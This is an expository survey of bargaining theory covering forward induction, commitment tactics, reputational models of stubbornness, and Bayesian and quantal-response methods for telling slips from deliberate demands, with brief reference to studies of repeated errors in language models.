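A surprising move may show what a player plans to do next, even if both players know each other's preferences perfectly. In *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, Dekel (1990) studied players who make their offers at the same time and have two chances to agree. This setup might describe representatives who must consult the people they represent before responding to an unexpected offer.

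In a simple bargaining game, each player says "high" or "low", and they agree as soon as at least one says "low". A player who says "low" then gets 1, and a player who says "high" gets 2. If both say "high" in both rounds, they get nothing. Suppose both expect the seller to say "high" and the buyer to say "low" in the first round, but the buyer also says "high", giving up the 1 he was sure to get by saying "low".

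If the buyer planned to say "low" in the second round, he would get only d, which is less than the 1 he gave up, so his refusal makes sense only if he means to say "high" again. If the seller follows this reasoning, she says "low" and he gets 2d, which is more than 1 whenever d is above one half. He then gains by refusing the expected agreement, so it fails.

In Dekel's full model, the players can propose many different divisions. An immediate agreement survives only if each player's share of the total is larger than that player's discount factor. If they are dividing 100 and both have a discount factor of 0.4, each must get more than 40. If both discount factors are 0.5 or higher, no division meets this condition for both players, and only inefficient outcomes remain. Patience therefore causes delay, and the delay signals that a player intends to be tough rather than revealing the player's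 preferences.

However, this result need not hold with three rounds. A refusal could then mean that the buyer will insist on "high" in the second round or only in the third, and the immediate agreement can survive. Dekel also suggests that anyone who finds the two-round result unreasonable should want a better justification for forward induction in other models.

Friedenberg (2019), in *Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty*, finds another reason for delay when both sides know what every deal is worth. Her players become uncertain about what will happen only after a surprising move. They reason strategically, and keep treating each other as rational as long as the moves they have seen allow it. Delay can still occur, because a good offer made too early may raise the other side's hopes. A seller might be happy to settle at 250 today but hold back the offer for fear that the buyer would then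 expect 230 next week. Friedenberg calls the cause second-order optimism.

The *Supplement to "Bargaining Under Strategic Uncertainty"* (2019) argues that private information is often a poor explanation for delay in long relationships. A firm and a union that have negotiated for years have seen each other make concessions and have had time to learn what the other wants. If the firm suspects that the union cannot concede, it must believe that the union has lost an ability it once had. This can happen if, for instance, the union gives its leader new incentives, but the firm has good reason to find out about those.

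Her own explanation also has limits, because delay in the three-round game depends partly on ruling out some beliefs from the start. She shows that if players in that game could hold every relevant belief about each other, sophisticated reasoning would lead them to agree at once on the subgame perfect division. She leaves open whether a model containing all of these beliefs exists.

### Objections to forward induction

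Economists usually credit Joseph Stiglitz with the objection that if a surprising move changes what the other side believes, then failing to make it should change those beliefs too. Suppose that all buyers in the delay example are expected to pay 40 at once, but one waits until the deal is worth 80 percent as much and then offers 30. If his value were 100, he would get 56 by waiting instead of 60 by paying at once, so the intuitive criterion rules out this type. If his value were 60, he would get 24 instead of 20. The seller concludes that his value is 60 and accepts.

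But once she reasons this way, she should also conclude that a buyer who does not wait has a value of 100, and ask him for 50. He then gets 50 by trading at once and 56 by waiting, so he waits too, and she can't infer a buyer's value from the delay. The criterion ruled him out because 56 is less than the 60 he would get by trading at once, but he can no longer get 60. The objection does not apply to the 34-day wait, because there the seller already charges 50 to buyers who trade immediately.

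A different problem with that longer wait is that its length does not depend on how common each type is. Even if only one buyer in a thousand had a value of 100, the other 999 would wait 34 days to distinguish themselves from him. In *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, Cai, Riley and Ye (2006) propose a test that lets groups of similar types deviate together. It is somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion but avoids selecting equilibria that separate the types when separating them makes no sense.

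Wolitzky generalizes Stiglitz's objection, arguing that if players can explain their deviations, a model should include those explanations and the conclusions others draw from them. One response, by Tommaso Denti, is to make it costly to observe the other side's move. Nobody will incur that cost to watch for a move that never happens, so a threat to punish that move cannot support an equilibrium. In Cho and Kreps's best-known example, this leads to the same equilibrium as the intuitive criterion when the cost is very small, but the two approaches do not always give the same result.

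Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He, and later Daniel Clark and Fudenberg, instead model a large population of people who learn from experience. Players sometimes try unfamiliar moves while learning, so others find out what sort of person makes them. Clark and Fudenberg derive a condition from this process that is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game. Their work supports forward induction best where people bargain often with many partners, as on a large online marketplace, and less where two firms are negotiating a merger for the first time.

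Forward induction also assumes that nobody makes the surprising move by mistake. A buyer who applies D1 to a demand for 270 becomes certain that the machine is worth 240 to the seller, even though a seller with a value of 200 may have meant to type 250. Given the buyer's initial estimate of 20 percent, accepting is worthwhile only if sellers with the higher value ask for 270 at least 8/3 times as often as the others, counting both deliberate demands and slips. He cannot learn whether they do from D1, which is based only on who has most to gain from the demand.

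Some theorists build errors into the model. Steven Matthews and Leonard Mirman (1983) and Hans Carlsson and Sudipto Dasgupta (1997) assumed that the other side observes each signal with some noise. Bayes' rule then always applies, so no special criterion is needed to interpret an unexpected move. The buyer's conclusion depends on how large the errors are and how often each type makes the move on purpose.

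## Reading the surprise as a commitment

A seller who asks for 270 may have nothing to reveal about the machine. Both sides may know exactly what it is worth to each of them, and she may have made it impossible for herself to accept less. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why this could help her, writing that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". If both know that any price between 200 and 300 beats no deal, then at every price in between at least one of them would have accepted a worse one, and the other knows it. These limits alone therefore don't determine the price. People concede because they expect the other side not to, so a bargainer who visibly cannot concede has the advantage.

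How the buyer should respond depends on what he can see. If the seller announces a commitment and he can check that it binds her, he can only take the 30 or walk away. If he sees her try to commit but does not know whether it worked, he has to estimate the chance that it did. She may also announce nothing and keep asking for 270 until he starts to believe that she always will.

### Commitments that the other side can see

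Schelling's example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. He does not have to deceive the seller, because he really won't pay more.

The bet is useless if the seller never hears of it. If she does, she may be able to undo it by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threatening to sell for $16,000 if the offer is refused, which would leave the third party with nothing. The buyer would be harder to release if he had bet with many people at once.

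Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever says them first wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, a commitment takes effect when the writer signs it, and the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. A seller may sign a binding demand for 270 while the buyer's binding offer of 230 is already in the post. They then cannot trade, even though neither has made a mistake.

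People can also commit themselves without meaning to. Schelling describes union officials who tell their members that the employer can afford $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. The officials may then lose their posts if they accept $1.60. He adds that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident. The difference hardly matters to the employer once the members are angry, because a careless speech can bind the officials as firmly as a planned one.

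The advantage of committing first depends on how long commitments last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players in Rubinstein's game can commit to a minimum share at the start of every round. The commitments are visible, cost a little, and expire at the end of the round. A principal might set such limits for a delegate before each meeting.

The player making the proposal has no reason to commit, since she already decides what to propose and would only incur the cost. The responder knows this and commits to the largest share she would still rather offer than wait. Let x be the proposer's share. If the round fails, she becomes the responder and gets 1 − x a round later, so with d = 0.9 the responder can push her down to

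x = 0.9(1 − x),

or 47.4 percent. This reverses Rubinstein's division, which gives the proposer 52.6. A buyer who turns down 47.4 may therefore be neither slipping nor stubborn, if he was able to set himself a limit before the round began. With a single round and nothing to divide afterwards, the responder gets everything. If commitments outlast the round, as in models by Tore Ellingsen and Miettinen, both sides try to commit to incompatible demands and agreement takes longer.

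### Attempts that may fail

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled the risk that both sides commit to incompatible demands. Two bargainers simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment and what share to demand. Each then learns privately how much it would lose by backing down. If their demands are incompatible and neither backs down, both get nothing. Crawford found that when large losses from backing down are sufficiently unlikely, every equilibrium includes some chance of impasse, although both sides know that a deal would benefit them.

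*Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reproduces this in a simpler version. Suppose each side's commitment has a 20 percent chance of holding and can otherwise be abandoned without penalty. If both sides back down, they split the difference between their demands. In one equilibrium, the seller and the buyer each demand 60 of the 100. A buyer whose commitment has failed can back down, which gives him 40 if the seller's commitment held and 50 if it failed, or 48 on average. If he holds out, he has an 80 percent chance of getting 60 and otherwise gets nothing, which also averages 48. He is therefore willing to back down, and so is the seller if her commitment fails. But there is a 4 percent chance that both commitments hold and the whole surplus is lost.

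They could avoid this by both asking for 50, but neither would keep to it. If the buyer asks for 50, the seller can ask for 60. She then gets 60 when only her commitment holds, 50 when only his holds, 55 when both fail and nothing when both hold:

0.16 × 60 + 0.16 × 50 + 0.64 × 55 = 52.8.

A small risk of losing everything is worth taking for a good chance of getting more.

Dutta also shows that this result depends on costs being either zero or prohibitive. If backing down can instead cost anything within a range, and both sides face the same cost and learn it almost exactly before deciding, disagreement cannot occur in equilibrium. The larger the seller's demand, the less the buyer gets by conceding, and the more likely he is to stick to his own demand. If one side has asked for noticeably more than the other, either both stick or the greedier side backs down, so neither gains by overreaching.

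The same point holds in a later model, from Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where a player who backs down pays a penalty that increases with the amount conceded. Say the buyer has asked for 50 out of 100 and the penalty is twice what he gives up. If the seller demands 70, the buyer would have to give up 20 and pay a penalty of 40, which would leave him with −10, so he won't concede. If she demands 55, he gives up 5, pays 10 and keeps 35, which he may prefer to another round. A very tough demand can therefore commit the other side to its position instead of forcing it to give way.

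Negotiators often announce positions that few people expect them to keep. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Alexis Tsipras, the Greek prime minister, who assured voters in May 2015 that his government would not back down on pensions and labour issues. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that broke almost all of his "red lines" in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package.

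Tatur studies commitments that hardly ever hold. The players attempt them anyway, ask for slightly more than is available, and nearly always meet in between. If each commitment holds with probability q, equally placed players who care only about money demand

(1 + q)/2

of the surplus. That gives 60 percent when q is 20 percent, as in the example above, and 51 percent when q is 2 percent. As q approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Here that is an equal split. If q were exactly zero, any division could be an equilibrium of the same game, so even a commitment that almost always fails has a large effect.

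The formula also gives a rough check on a surprising demand. For both sides to ask for 70, their commitments would have to hold 40 percent of the time. A buyer who thinks they hold 2 percent of the time should look for another explanation, unless one side's commitments hold much more often than the other's. If the seller's commitments hold three times as often as the buyer's, she gets 75 in the limit, however rarely either side's commitments hold.

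### A reputation for stubbornness

Often the buyer has no bet or speech to examine and sees only that the seller has not moved. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models this by giving each player a small probability of being a stubborn type who insists on a fixed share. Flexible types can imitate stubborn ones for as long as they like.

The seller (player 1) demands a share a of the surplus and the buyer (player 2) demands a share b, which together exceed the whole surplus. At any moment, either can concede by accepting the other's demand. Delay reduces the value of a deal at rate r1 for the seller and r2 for the buyer.

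Consider a flexible buyer who thinks about waiting a short time h before conceding. He would get 1 − a by conceding now, so waiting costs him r2(1 − a)h. If the seller concedes at rate λ1, she gives in during that time with probability λ1h. He would then get b instead of 1 − a, a gain of a + b − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal when

λ1 = r2(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

In equilibrium she must concede at exactly this rate. If she conceded faster, he would strictly prefer to wait, and if she conceded more slowly, he would give in immediately. By the same reasoning, he concedes at rate λ2 = r1(1 − b)/(a + b − 1). Each player's rate depends on the other's impatience because it must keep the other willing to wait.

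Only flexible players concede, so each day without a concession makes stubbornness more likely. If a player is stubborn with prior probability z and does not concede at the very start, the probability after time t is

z × e^(λt),

and it reaches 100 percent at T = −ln(z)/λ.

Suppose both demand 60, so the seller asks for a price of 260 and the buyer offers 240. Let delay cost each of them 10 percent a month (a discount rate of 0.1), and let the prior probability of stubbornness be 5 percent for her and 1 percent for him. Both concession rates are then

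0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 per month.

He would become certain that she was stubborn after 15 months, and she would become certain that he was after 23. But both must become certain at the same moment. If he were certain after 15 months while she still thought he might be flexible, he would concede right then if he could. She would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which would contradict the constant rate at which she concedes.

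The slower player must therefore catch up at the start, so the buyer concedes immediately with probability 80 percent. If he does not, the probability that he is stubborn rises, by Bayes' rule, from 1 percent to 5 percent, the same as hers. The two probabilities then rise together, to 14 percent after five months, 37 percent after ten and 100 percent after fifteen. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe this as a race in which the loser needs a head start. The players cannot both concede at the start with positive probability, because each would then rather wait an instant to see whether the other does.

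A flexible seller expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, and a flexible buyer expects 40, the same as he would get by giving in at once. The two sides never agree only if both are stubborn, which happens once in 2,000 negotiations. If each side had a 5 percent prior probability of being stubborn, neither would concede at the start, and flexible players would expect only 40 each. The remaining 20 would be lost to delay, even though at least one side is flexible in more than 99 percent of cases.

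### Why asking for more can weaken a player

The seller in this example might try 70 instead of 60. If buyers still think she is stubborn with probability 5 percent, her results are as follows:

| Seller's demand | Who may concede at once | Probability | Flexible seller's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Buyer | 80% | 56 |
| 70 | Buyer | 46% | 54 |
| 80 | Seller | 50% | 40 |

When the seller demands more, the buyer gets less by conceding, so he loses less by waiting. She then needs to concede only slowly to keep him indifferent between conceding and waiting, so her failure to concede is weaker evidence that she is stubborn. Her reputation for stubbornness therefore builds more slowly, and if she demands 80, the buyer establishes his before she establishes hers.

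The same effect is stronger when stubborn types are rarer. Suppose the seller demands 60 and the buyer demands 50. The buyer's reputation for stubbornness then grows at a rate of 0.5 per month and the seller's at 0.4. If each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, the seller concedes immediately with probability 60 percent. If the chance is one in a million, that probability rises to 94 percent. Reputations take longer to build from a lower starting point, so the buyer's faster growth gives him a larger advantage.

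Abreu and Gul conclude that delay disappears as the prior probabilities of stubbornness approach zero in proportion to each other, provided that stubborn types make a wide enough range of demands. A flexible seller then gets about r2/(r1 + r2) and a flexible buyer r1/(r1 + r2), as in Rubinstein's game with rapid offers. Unlike Rubinstein's division, theirs does not depend on who can make offers more quickly.

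Moderate differences in the priors hardly matter in this limit. In a variant by Kambe, players choose their demands and then, with a small probability, become committed to them. They choose demands that add up to 100 and would tie the race. If the seller becomes committed with probability three in a million and the buyer with probability one in a million, she gets only 52. Tatur's model would give her 75. Tatur notes that reputation models depend on the ratio of the logarithms of the probabilities, not on the ratio of the probabilities. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that in a long race, a reputation that grows at a faster exponential rate overcomes any fixed proportional lead the other had at the start. A buyer who knows only that the seller is three times as likely as he is to be committed therefore still needs to know whether she can keep up a long standoff.

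### What one soft move gives away

Suppose the seller has held her price at 260 for six months and then asks for 258. A stubborn seller would never do this, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she is stubborn falls to zero. Because the buyer may still be stubborn, Myerson's 1991 argument implies that she will have to accept his price almost immediately if the two can make offers frequently.

She will refuse 240 only if she expects him to give way soon. Each time he fails to do so, she becomes more convinced that he is stubborn, so she must give in by some latest date. Just before that date, waiting longer is worthwhile only if he is very likely to give way during most of the little time that remains. The same reasoning applies to the last fraction of that time, and to ever shorter fractions after it. These expected concessions soon account for the whole probability that he is flexible.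 She therefore cannot rationally hold out that long, and the latest possible date gets earlier until it is almost the present.

A price cut of 2 therefore costs her about 20. Abreu and Gul use this argument to show, rather than assume, that a flexible player's only sensible choices are to keep imitating the stubborn type or to give in completely. The argument also explains why the exact bargaining procedure stops mattering once offers are frequent.

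Real negotiators often haggle in small steps, and Fanning and Wolitzky call the prediction that they won't "somewhat counterfactual". The prediction depends on stubborn types being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul mention a type who demands 60 but would accept anything above 48. An offer of 48 might then be a reasonable attempt at a settlement rather than a surrender, and the details of the bargaining procedure could matter again. In Dutta's later model, where concession is costly but possible, some equilibria begin with extreme demands that soften over time, so a lower demand does not reveal that the negotiator was bluffing.

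The argument also assumes that stubborn players never make mistakes and that both sides remember earlier offers. If a stubborn seller could type 258 by mistake, a single such offer would no longer prove that the seller is flexible. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that an artificial agent that could verifiably forget past offers could not sustain threats based on reputation.

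### How much depends on the stubborn types

In the models of private information, a player could treat any unexpected offer as proof of weakness, and this supported many different outcomes. Stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's model prevent such inferences. Some always demand 60, however the demand is interpreted, so the other side can never conclude that only a flexible player would demand 60.

*Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2022) changes one assumption by letting stubborn players choose their opening demand, though they still cannot concede. For example, a political leader might know that retreating from a public demand would end their career, and choose the demand with that in mind. Other governments do not know whether the leader is in this position.

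With this change, the old problem returns. Suppose everyone expects both sides to open with 90. Flexible players get 10 each, and delay consumes the other 80. A flexible player who opens with 60 instead still gets 10, because nobody expects a stubborn player to demand 60, so the other side concludes that she is flexible and waits for her to give in. Sanktjohanser shows, by varying which demands people associate with stubbornness, that a flexible player can get any feasible payoff when stubborn types are rare, and that delay can last any length of time. The result survives the D1 criterion.

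Her equilibria treat the two players alike, so they differ in how much is wasted rather than in who gets more. Even so, a buyer who hears a demand for 70 cannot work out what it means just from how rare stubborn sellers are and what delay costs. He also needs to know which demands stubborn sellers usually make.

Delay can also persist for a different reason, even if stubborn types are extremely rare and make fixed demands. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) adds private production costs. Suppose the machine is worth either 200 or 280 to the seller, and the buyer offers 250. A seller with a value of 280 would lose by accepting, so her refusal is credible without any reputation for stubbornness, though it looks like stubbornness. She demands the entire surplus, and the deal comes late because a seller with a value of 200 would otherwise imitate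 her. The buyer makes such a low offer only if the gap between the values is large and the lower value is likely enough.

Good alternatives can remove the incentive to seem stubborn. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 100, each could get 40 elsewhere, and the only stubborn types demand 70. A buyer convinced that the seller was stubborn would leave, because accepting would give him only 30. A flexible seller would therefore gain nothing by convincing him. In a model of this kind by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, flexible players reveal themselves and agree at once on Rubinstein's division. Fanning and Wolitzky add that good alternatives matter less if some stubborn types are more moderate, since a demand for 55 would leave the buyer 45, more than he could get elsewhere.

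The calculations so far also depend on each side predicting the other's strategy correctly. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Wolitzky without this requirement. A player who becomes committed to an announced position with probability z can still guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln z) against a flexible opponent who is rational but may hold mistaken beliefs. If z is 1 percent, that share is about 18 of the 100. To secure it, the player first asks for 18, then raises the demand enough to make up for any delay. A rising demand may therefore be part of a commitment too.

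### Ultimatums that put a demand to the test

Sometimes a third party can establish whether a demand has a real basis. In *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021), a justified player has a claim that evidence can support, never accepts less, and threatens to go to court as soon as the evidence is ready. An unjustified player can concede, wait or bluff with the same threat. The other side then either gives in or pays for a court to decide the case, and the court can tell the two types apart. In practice, most such threats never reach a decision. For example, more than 95 percent of salary arbitration cases in the National Hockey League settle before the hearing.

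In the basic reputation model, holding out always makes a player look more stubborn. Here it can have the opposite effect, because a justified player should eventually produce an ultimatum. Say the buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the seller's claim is justified. By now, a justified seller would have threatened to go to court with probability 60 percent and a bluffer with probability 20 percent. If she has done neither that nor conceded, and both types were equally unlikely to concede, the probability that she is justified falls to

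0.5 × 0.4/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 33 percent.

If bluffers issue ultimatums more often than justified players do, silence helps her reputation instead.

When justified types are very rare and could make many different demands, the opportunity to issue ultimatums never helps an unjustified player. Suppose only the seller has it. If evidence would reach a justified seller at a faster rate than her discount rate, the faster rate replaces the discount rate in Abreu and Gul's formula. With discount rates of 0.1 on both sides and evidence arriving at a rate of 0.3, an unjustified seller's share drops from 50 to

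0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25 percent.

She is treated as though she were three times as impatient, since each month without an ultimatum counts against her.

Giving both sides quick access to a court can make matters worse. Ekmekci and Zhang find equilibria in which neither side ever becomes certain that the other's claim is justified. The probability that it is justified may settle at some level or keep falling towards zero, while both sides continue to concede and issue threats at a steady rate. Costly delay then remains even if almost nobody has a justified claim.

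## Weighing commitment against error with Bayes' rule

Selten's trembles vanish in the limit, and Abreu and Gul's stubborn types never err, but real sellers mistype prices and misread their notes at some steady rate. *S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises vanishing trembles as too restrictive, because sizeable deviations are "the rule rather than the exception". If slips keep a positive probability and can produce any demand, the buyer can use Bayes' rule to update beliefs after any demand, even an unexpected one.

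The rule is easiest to apply to odds. For any two explanations of a move,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of sellers are stubborn types who always demand 70 of the 100. The other 98 percent are flexible. Of these flexible sellers, 5 percent bluff by demanding 70 and 3 percent make a slip, and a tenth of the slips produce a demand for 70. The prior odds that a seller is stubborn are 2 to 98. A flexible seller demands 70 5.3 percent of the time and a stubborn one always does, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.053, or about 19. The posterior odds are then about 38 to 98, so a seller who demands 70 has about a 28 percent probability of being stubborn.

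Counting sellers gives the same answer and separates the bluffs from the slips. Out of 100,000 sellers, 7,194 demand 70:

| Explanation | Sellers who demand 70 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 2,000 | 28% |
| Bluff | 4,900 | 68% |
| Slip | 294 | 4% |

The demand makes the seller fourteen times as likely to be stubborn as before, but a bluff is still more than twice as likely as stubbornness. A slip is the least likely explanation, even though more sellers slip than are stubborn, because most slips produce a different number.

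A misplaced decimal point is easier to recognize. Suppose the seller asks for 2,500 instead of 250, and one slip in a hundred has this form, which makes about 29 sellers in 100,000. Hardly anyone would ask for 2,500 on purpose, since the machine is worth only 300 to the buyer. If one seller in a million does, a slip is about 300 times as likely as a deliberate demand. This slip is rarer than the one that produced 70, but the buyer can be far more confident about it because the other explanations are even rarer.

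### Asking for confirmation

The buyer might ask the seller whether she really means 70. A stubborn seller will say yes. Suppose a bluffer repeats the demand with probability 0.9. If slips are independent, a seller who slipped the first time will say 70 again only if she makes the same slip again, which has a probability of 0.3 percent, so about one of the 294 sellers who slipped will repeat the demand.

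But some errors last, like the misread instructions that could explain ten tough moves in a row. The seller's software may have the wrong target in its settings, for instance. Suppose such an error also recurs with probability 0.9. The probabilities after she confirms are then:

| Explanation | Before asking | Confirmed, independent slips | Confirmed, recurring slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 28% | 31% | 30% |
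| Bluff | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| Slip | 4% | 0.01% | 4% |

So a confirmation almost eliminates independent slips as an explanation, but it hardly separates stubborn sellers from bluffers or from sellers with a lasting error, because the likelihood ratio is close to 1 in both cases. Between stubborn sellers and bluffers, it is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

The decimal-point case is again different. If faulty software turns 250 into 2,500 and repeats the error in the confirmation with probability 0.9, an error is still about 265 times as likely as a deliberate demand after the price is confirmed. The buyer should therefore give more weight to the absurdity of the price than to the seller's assurance.

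How often errors recur depends on what causes them. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked each language model the same questions eight times and measured how often two wrong answers to a question were identical. For two sizes of the Qwen3 model with step-by-step reasoning switched on, wrong answers matched about 50 percent of the time on a set of 500 mathematics problems and 74 to 77 percent of the time on two multiple-choice tests. Switching reasoning off lowered the match rate in all ten comparisons. In the bargaining example, by contrast, a second independent slip would match the first only one time in ten.

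These figures overstate how often an error recurs, since the second answer may also be right. They also come from exam questions, and a model may err differently when quoting a price. Still, some errors recur very consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats in all 15 further attempts. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that on a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28 percent of cases no matter who ran them.

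Some of those errors depended on how the question was presented. When the experimenters shuffled the answer options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in only 56 percent of cases. A buyer facing an AI seller may therefore learn more by rewording his question than by repeating it. For instance, he could ask what price the seller's instructions specify. Rewording still doesn't rule out a bluff, because a bluffing seller knows what she said.

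### When to hold out

The buyer's payoffs are the same as when he was unsure whether the machine was worth 200 or 240 to the seller. He gets 30 if he concedes. If he holds out, he gets 50 from a flexible seller and nothing from a stubborn one. Ignoring the cost of delay, he should hold out if p, now the probability that the seller is stubborn, is below 40 percent. Holding out is worth 36 on average when p is 28 percent, and about 34 after a confirmation that rules out independent slips, so he should hold out in both cases. Whether a flexible seller bluffed or slipped doesn't affect this choice, because he expects 50 either way.

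The conclusion is sensitive to numbers that a buyer rarely knows well. If 3.5 percent of sellers were stubborn instead of 2 percent, p would be just above 40 percent and he should concede. He should also concede if only 2.5 percent of flexible sellers bluffed instead of 5 percent. Few buyers have met enough sellers to tell whether 2 percent or 3.5 percent of them are stubborn.

The buyer also has less reason to hold out if there are other sellers who cannot accept 50. Suppose another 1,000 sellers demand 70 because the machine is worth 260 to them, so they would lose money at 250. The share of sellers who won't settle at 250 rises to 37 percent, and the buyer's advantage from holding out almost disappears. To decide whether to hold out, he does not need to know whether a seller is committed or has a high value.

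Repeated confirmation can eventually change the buyer's decision. If bluffers repeat the demand with probability 0.9 each time and slips are independent, p passes 40 percent after the fifth confirmation. But the 0.9 applies when bluffers gain little by confirming, and if buyers begin to concede after five confirmations, bluffers have good reason to confirm five times.

### A soft offer from a tough seller

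A surprising concession changes beliefs much more sharply. Suppose the buyer has come to think that the seller is stubborn with probability 50 percent, and she then lowers her demand from 70 to 68. Say 20 percent of flexible sellers would do this at that point, and 1 percent of stubborn sellers would do it by mistake. Then

p = 0.5 × 0.01/(0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 4.8 percent.

In Abreu and Gul's model, where stubborn players never slip, p would fall to zero. Allowing for slips changes that result only slightly. The buyer could now get 32 by accepting, so he should hold out if p is below 36 percent. p would stay above that level only if stubborn sellers made this slip more than 11 percent of the time.

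A seller who really is stubborn therefore has difficulty recovering from one careless message. She can go back to 70 and say that 68 was a typing error, but a flexible seller who regrets the concession would say the same. If flexible sellers return to 70 and repeat it with probability 0.9 each time, she has to repeat it 25 times before the buyer's belief is back above 40 percent. Until then he will hold out, and since she cannot accept less, neither gets anything.

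### Which slips are likely

So far the slip rates have been assumptions. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a way to derive them from how much each mistake lowers a player's expected payoff. In a quantal response equilibrium, players do not always choose the best move, but larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. Each player also correctly anticipates the others' error rates.

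The most common version uses the logit formula. If one of two moves pays x more than the other on average, a player picks it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λx)),

where λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the player almost always picks the better move. With λ = 0.2, a player makes a mistake that costs 10 about 12 percent of the time, one that costs 20 about 1.8 percent of the time, and one that costs 30 only once in 400 decisions.

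Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that if players can make any move by mistake, every move in a sequential game such as bargaining has positive probability, so theorists no longer need criteria for choosing beliefs after impossible moves.

The machine whose value to the seller is either 200 or 240 shows how this works. The buyer starts with a 20 percent probability of 240, and she can ask for 250 or 270. To keep the calculation short, suppose that the only errors are in her choice between the two prices and in his response to 270. With λ = 0.2, the equilibrium is:

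- A seller with a value of 240 asks for 270 in 39 percent of cases.
- A seller with a value of 200 does so in 23 percent of cases.
- The buyer accepts 270 in 26 percent of cases.

With so few acceptances, asking for 270 is a mistake for both types. The 240 type loses about 2 on average by doing so and the 200 type about 6, so the 240 type makes the mistake more often. After hearing 270, the buyer raises the probability that the seller is the 240 type from 20 to 29 percent. Banks and Sobel's D1 criterion, which also compares what each type has to gain, would raise it to 100 percent. Under quantal response, the difference in incentives is only limited evidence of the seller's type.

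As λ grows and errors become rarer, this solution approaches the equilibrium that passed Milchtaich's test, where the buyer's belief after hearing 270 is 40 percent. It does not approach the equilibrium in which everyone asks for 250, because if the buyer nearly always refused 270, the 240 type's mistakes would become so much more common than the 200 type's that the buyer ought to accept. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, found that the logit version selects a single sequential equilibrium in almost all games. The logit version also predicted behaviour in signalling experiments, including some in which the intuitive criterion made a different prediction.

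The main weakness of quantal response for interpreting a surprise is how it models errors. It treats a player's errors at different decisions as independent, as Selten's trembles do, which excludes a seller who misreads her instructions once and acts on that misreading in every round. Expensive typing errors are as hard to explain with quantal response as with Myerson's proper equilibrium.

Allowing any pattern of errors would not solve the problem, because quantal response could then fit any behaviour, as Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Konstantin Kosenok showed in 2008. Goeree and colleagues reply that the theory makes strong predictions under the usual assumption that errors in judging the different moves are independent and follow the same distribution. That is a fair defence of the theory as a tool for analysing experiments, but the assumption excludes a seller whose instructions wrongly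 give the figure 70, because her errors all push towards that number.

One experiment illustrates Dekel's doubt that anyone could tell faulty thinking from unusual payoffs by behaviour alone. In a game similar to the one with Ann, Bob and the dollar, McKelvey and Palfrey had two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing sum or passing. At the last of four turns, a player could take 320 cents and leave the other 80, or pass and get 160 while the other got 640. A quarter of the players passed. Earlier work had explained this as altruism, and McKelvey and Palfrey found that errors of judgement could account for it as well.

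### Telling slips from intentions over many rounds

Bargainers who deal with each other repeatedly can use the record of past moves. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built software agents that treat the other side's intention as hidden and its move as noisy evidence of that intention. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma rather than a bargaining game. In each round, each side cooperates or defects. Defecting always gives a side a higher payoff in that round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Execution noise flipped each intended move with a fixed probability n, which the agents knew, and payoffs depended on the move actually made.

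Suppose an agent believes with probability p that the other side means to cooperate, and then sees it defect. The probability that the defection was a slip is

np/(np + (1 − n)(1 − p)).

This exceeds one half when p is greater than 1 − n. With 10 percent noise, an agent should forgive a single defection only if it was more than 90 percent confident beforehand that the other side intended to cooperate. The threshold is this high because an intended defection shows up as a defection 90 percent of the time, while intended cooperation does so only 10 percent of the time.

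Over h rounds, Mahadew and Shock compare two hypotheses: that the other side meant to cooperate throughout, which has a prior probability of p^h, and that it meant to defect throughout. The agent forgives up to

k = ½ × [h + ln(p^h/(1 − p^h))/ln((1 − n)/n)]

defections, rounded down. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, it would forgive up to half of the moves. The second term adjusts this for the agent's prior confidence, and the adjustment is smaller when each move is more informative. With 10 percent noise, a window of five rounds and a p of 0.907, which is what the agents had learned, k is 2.

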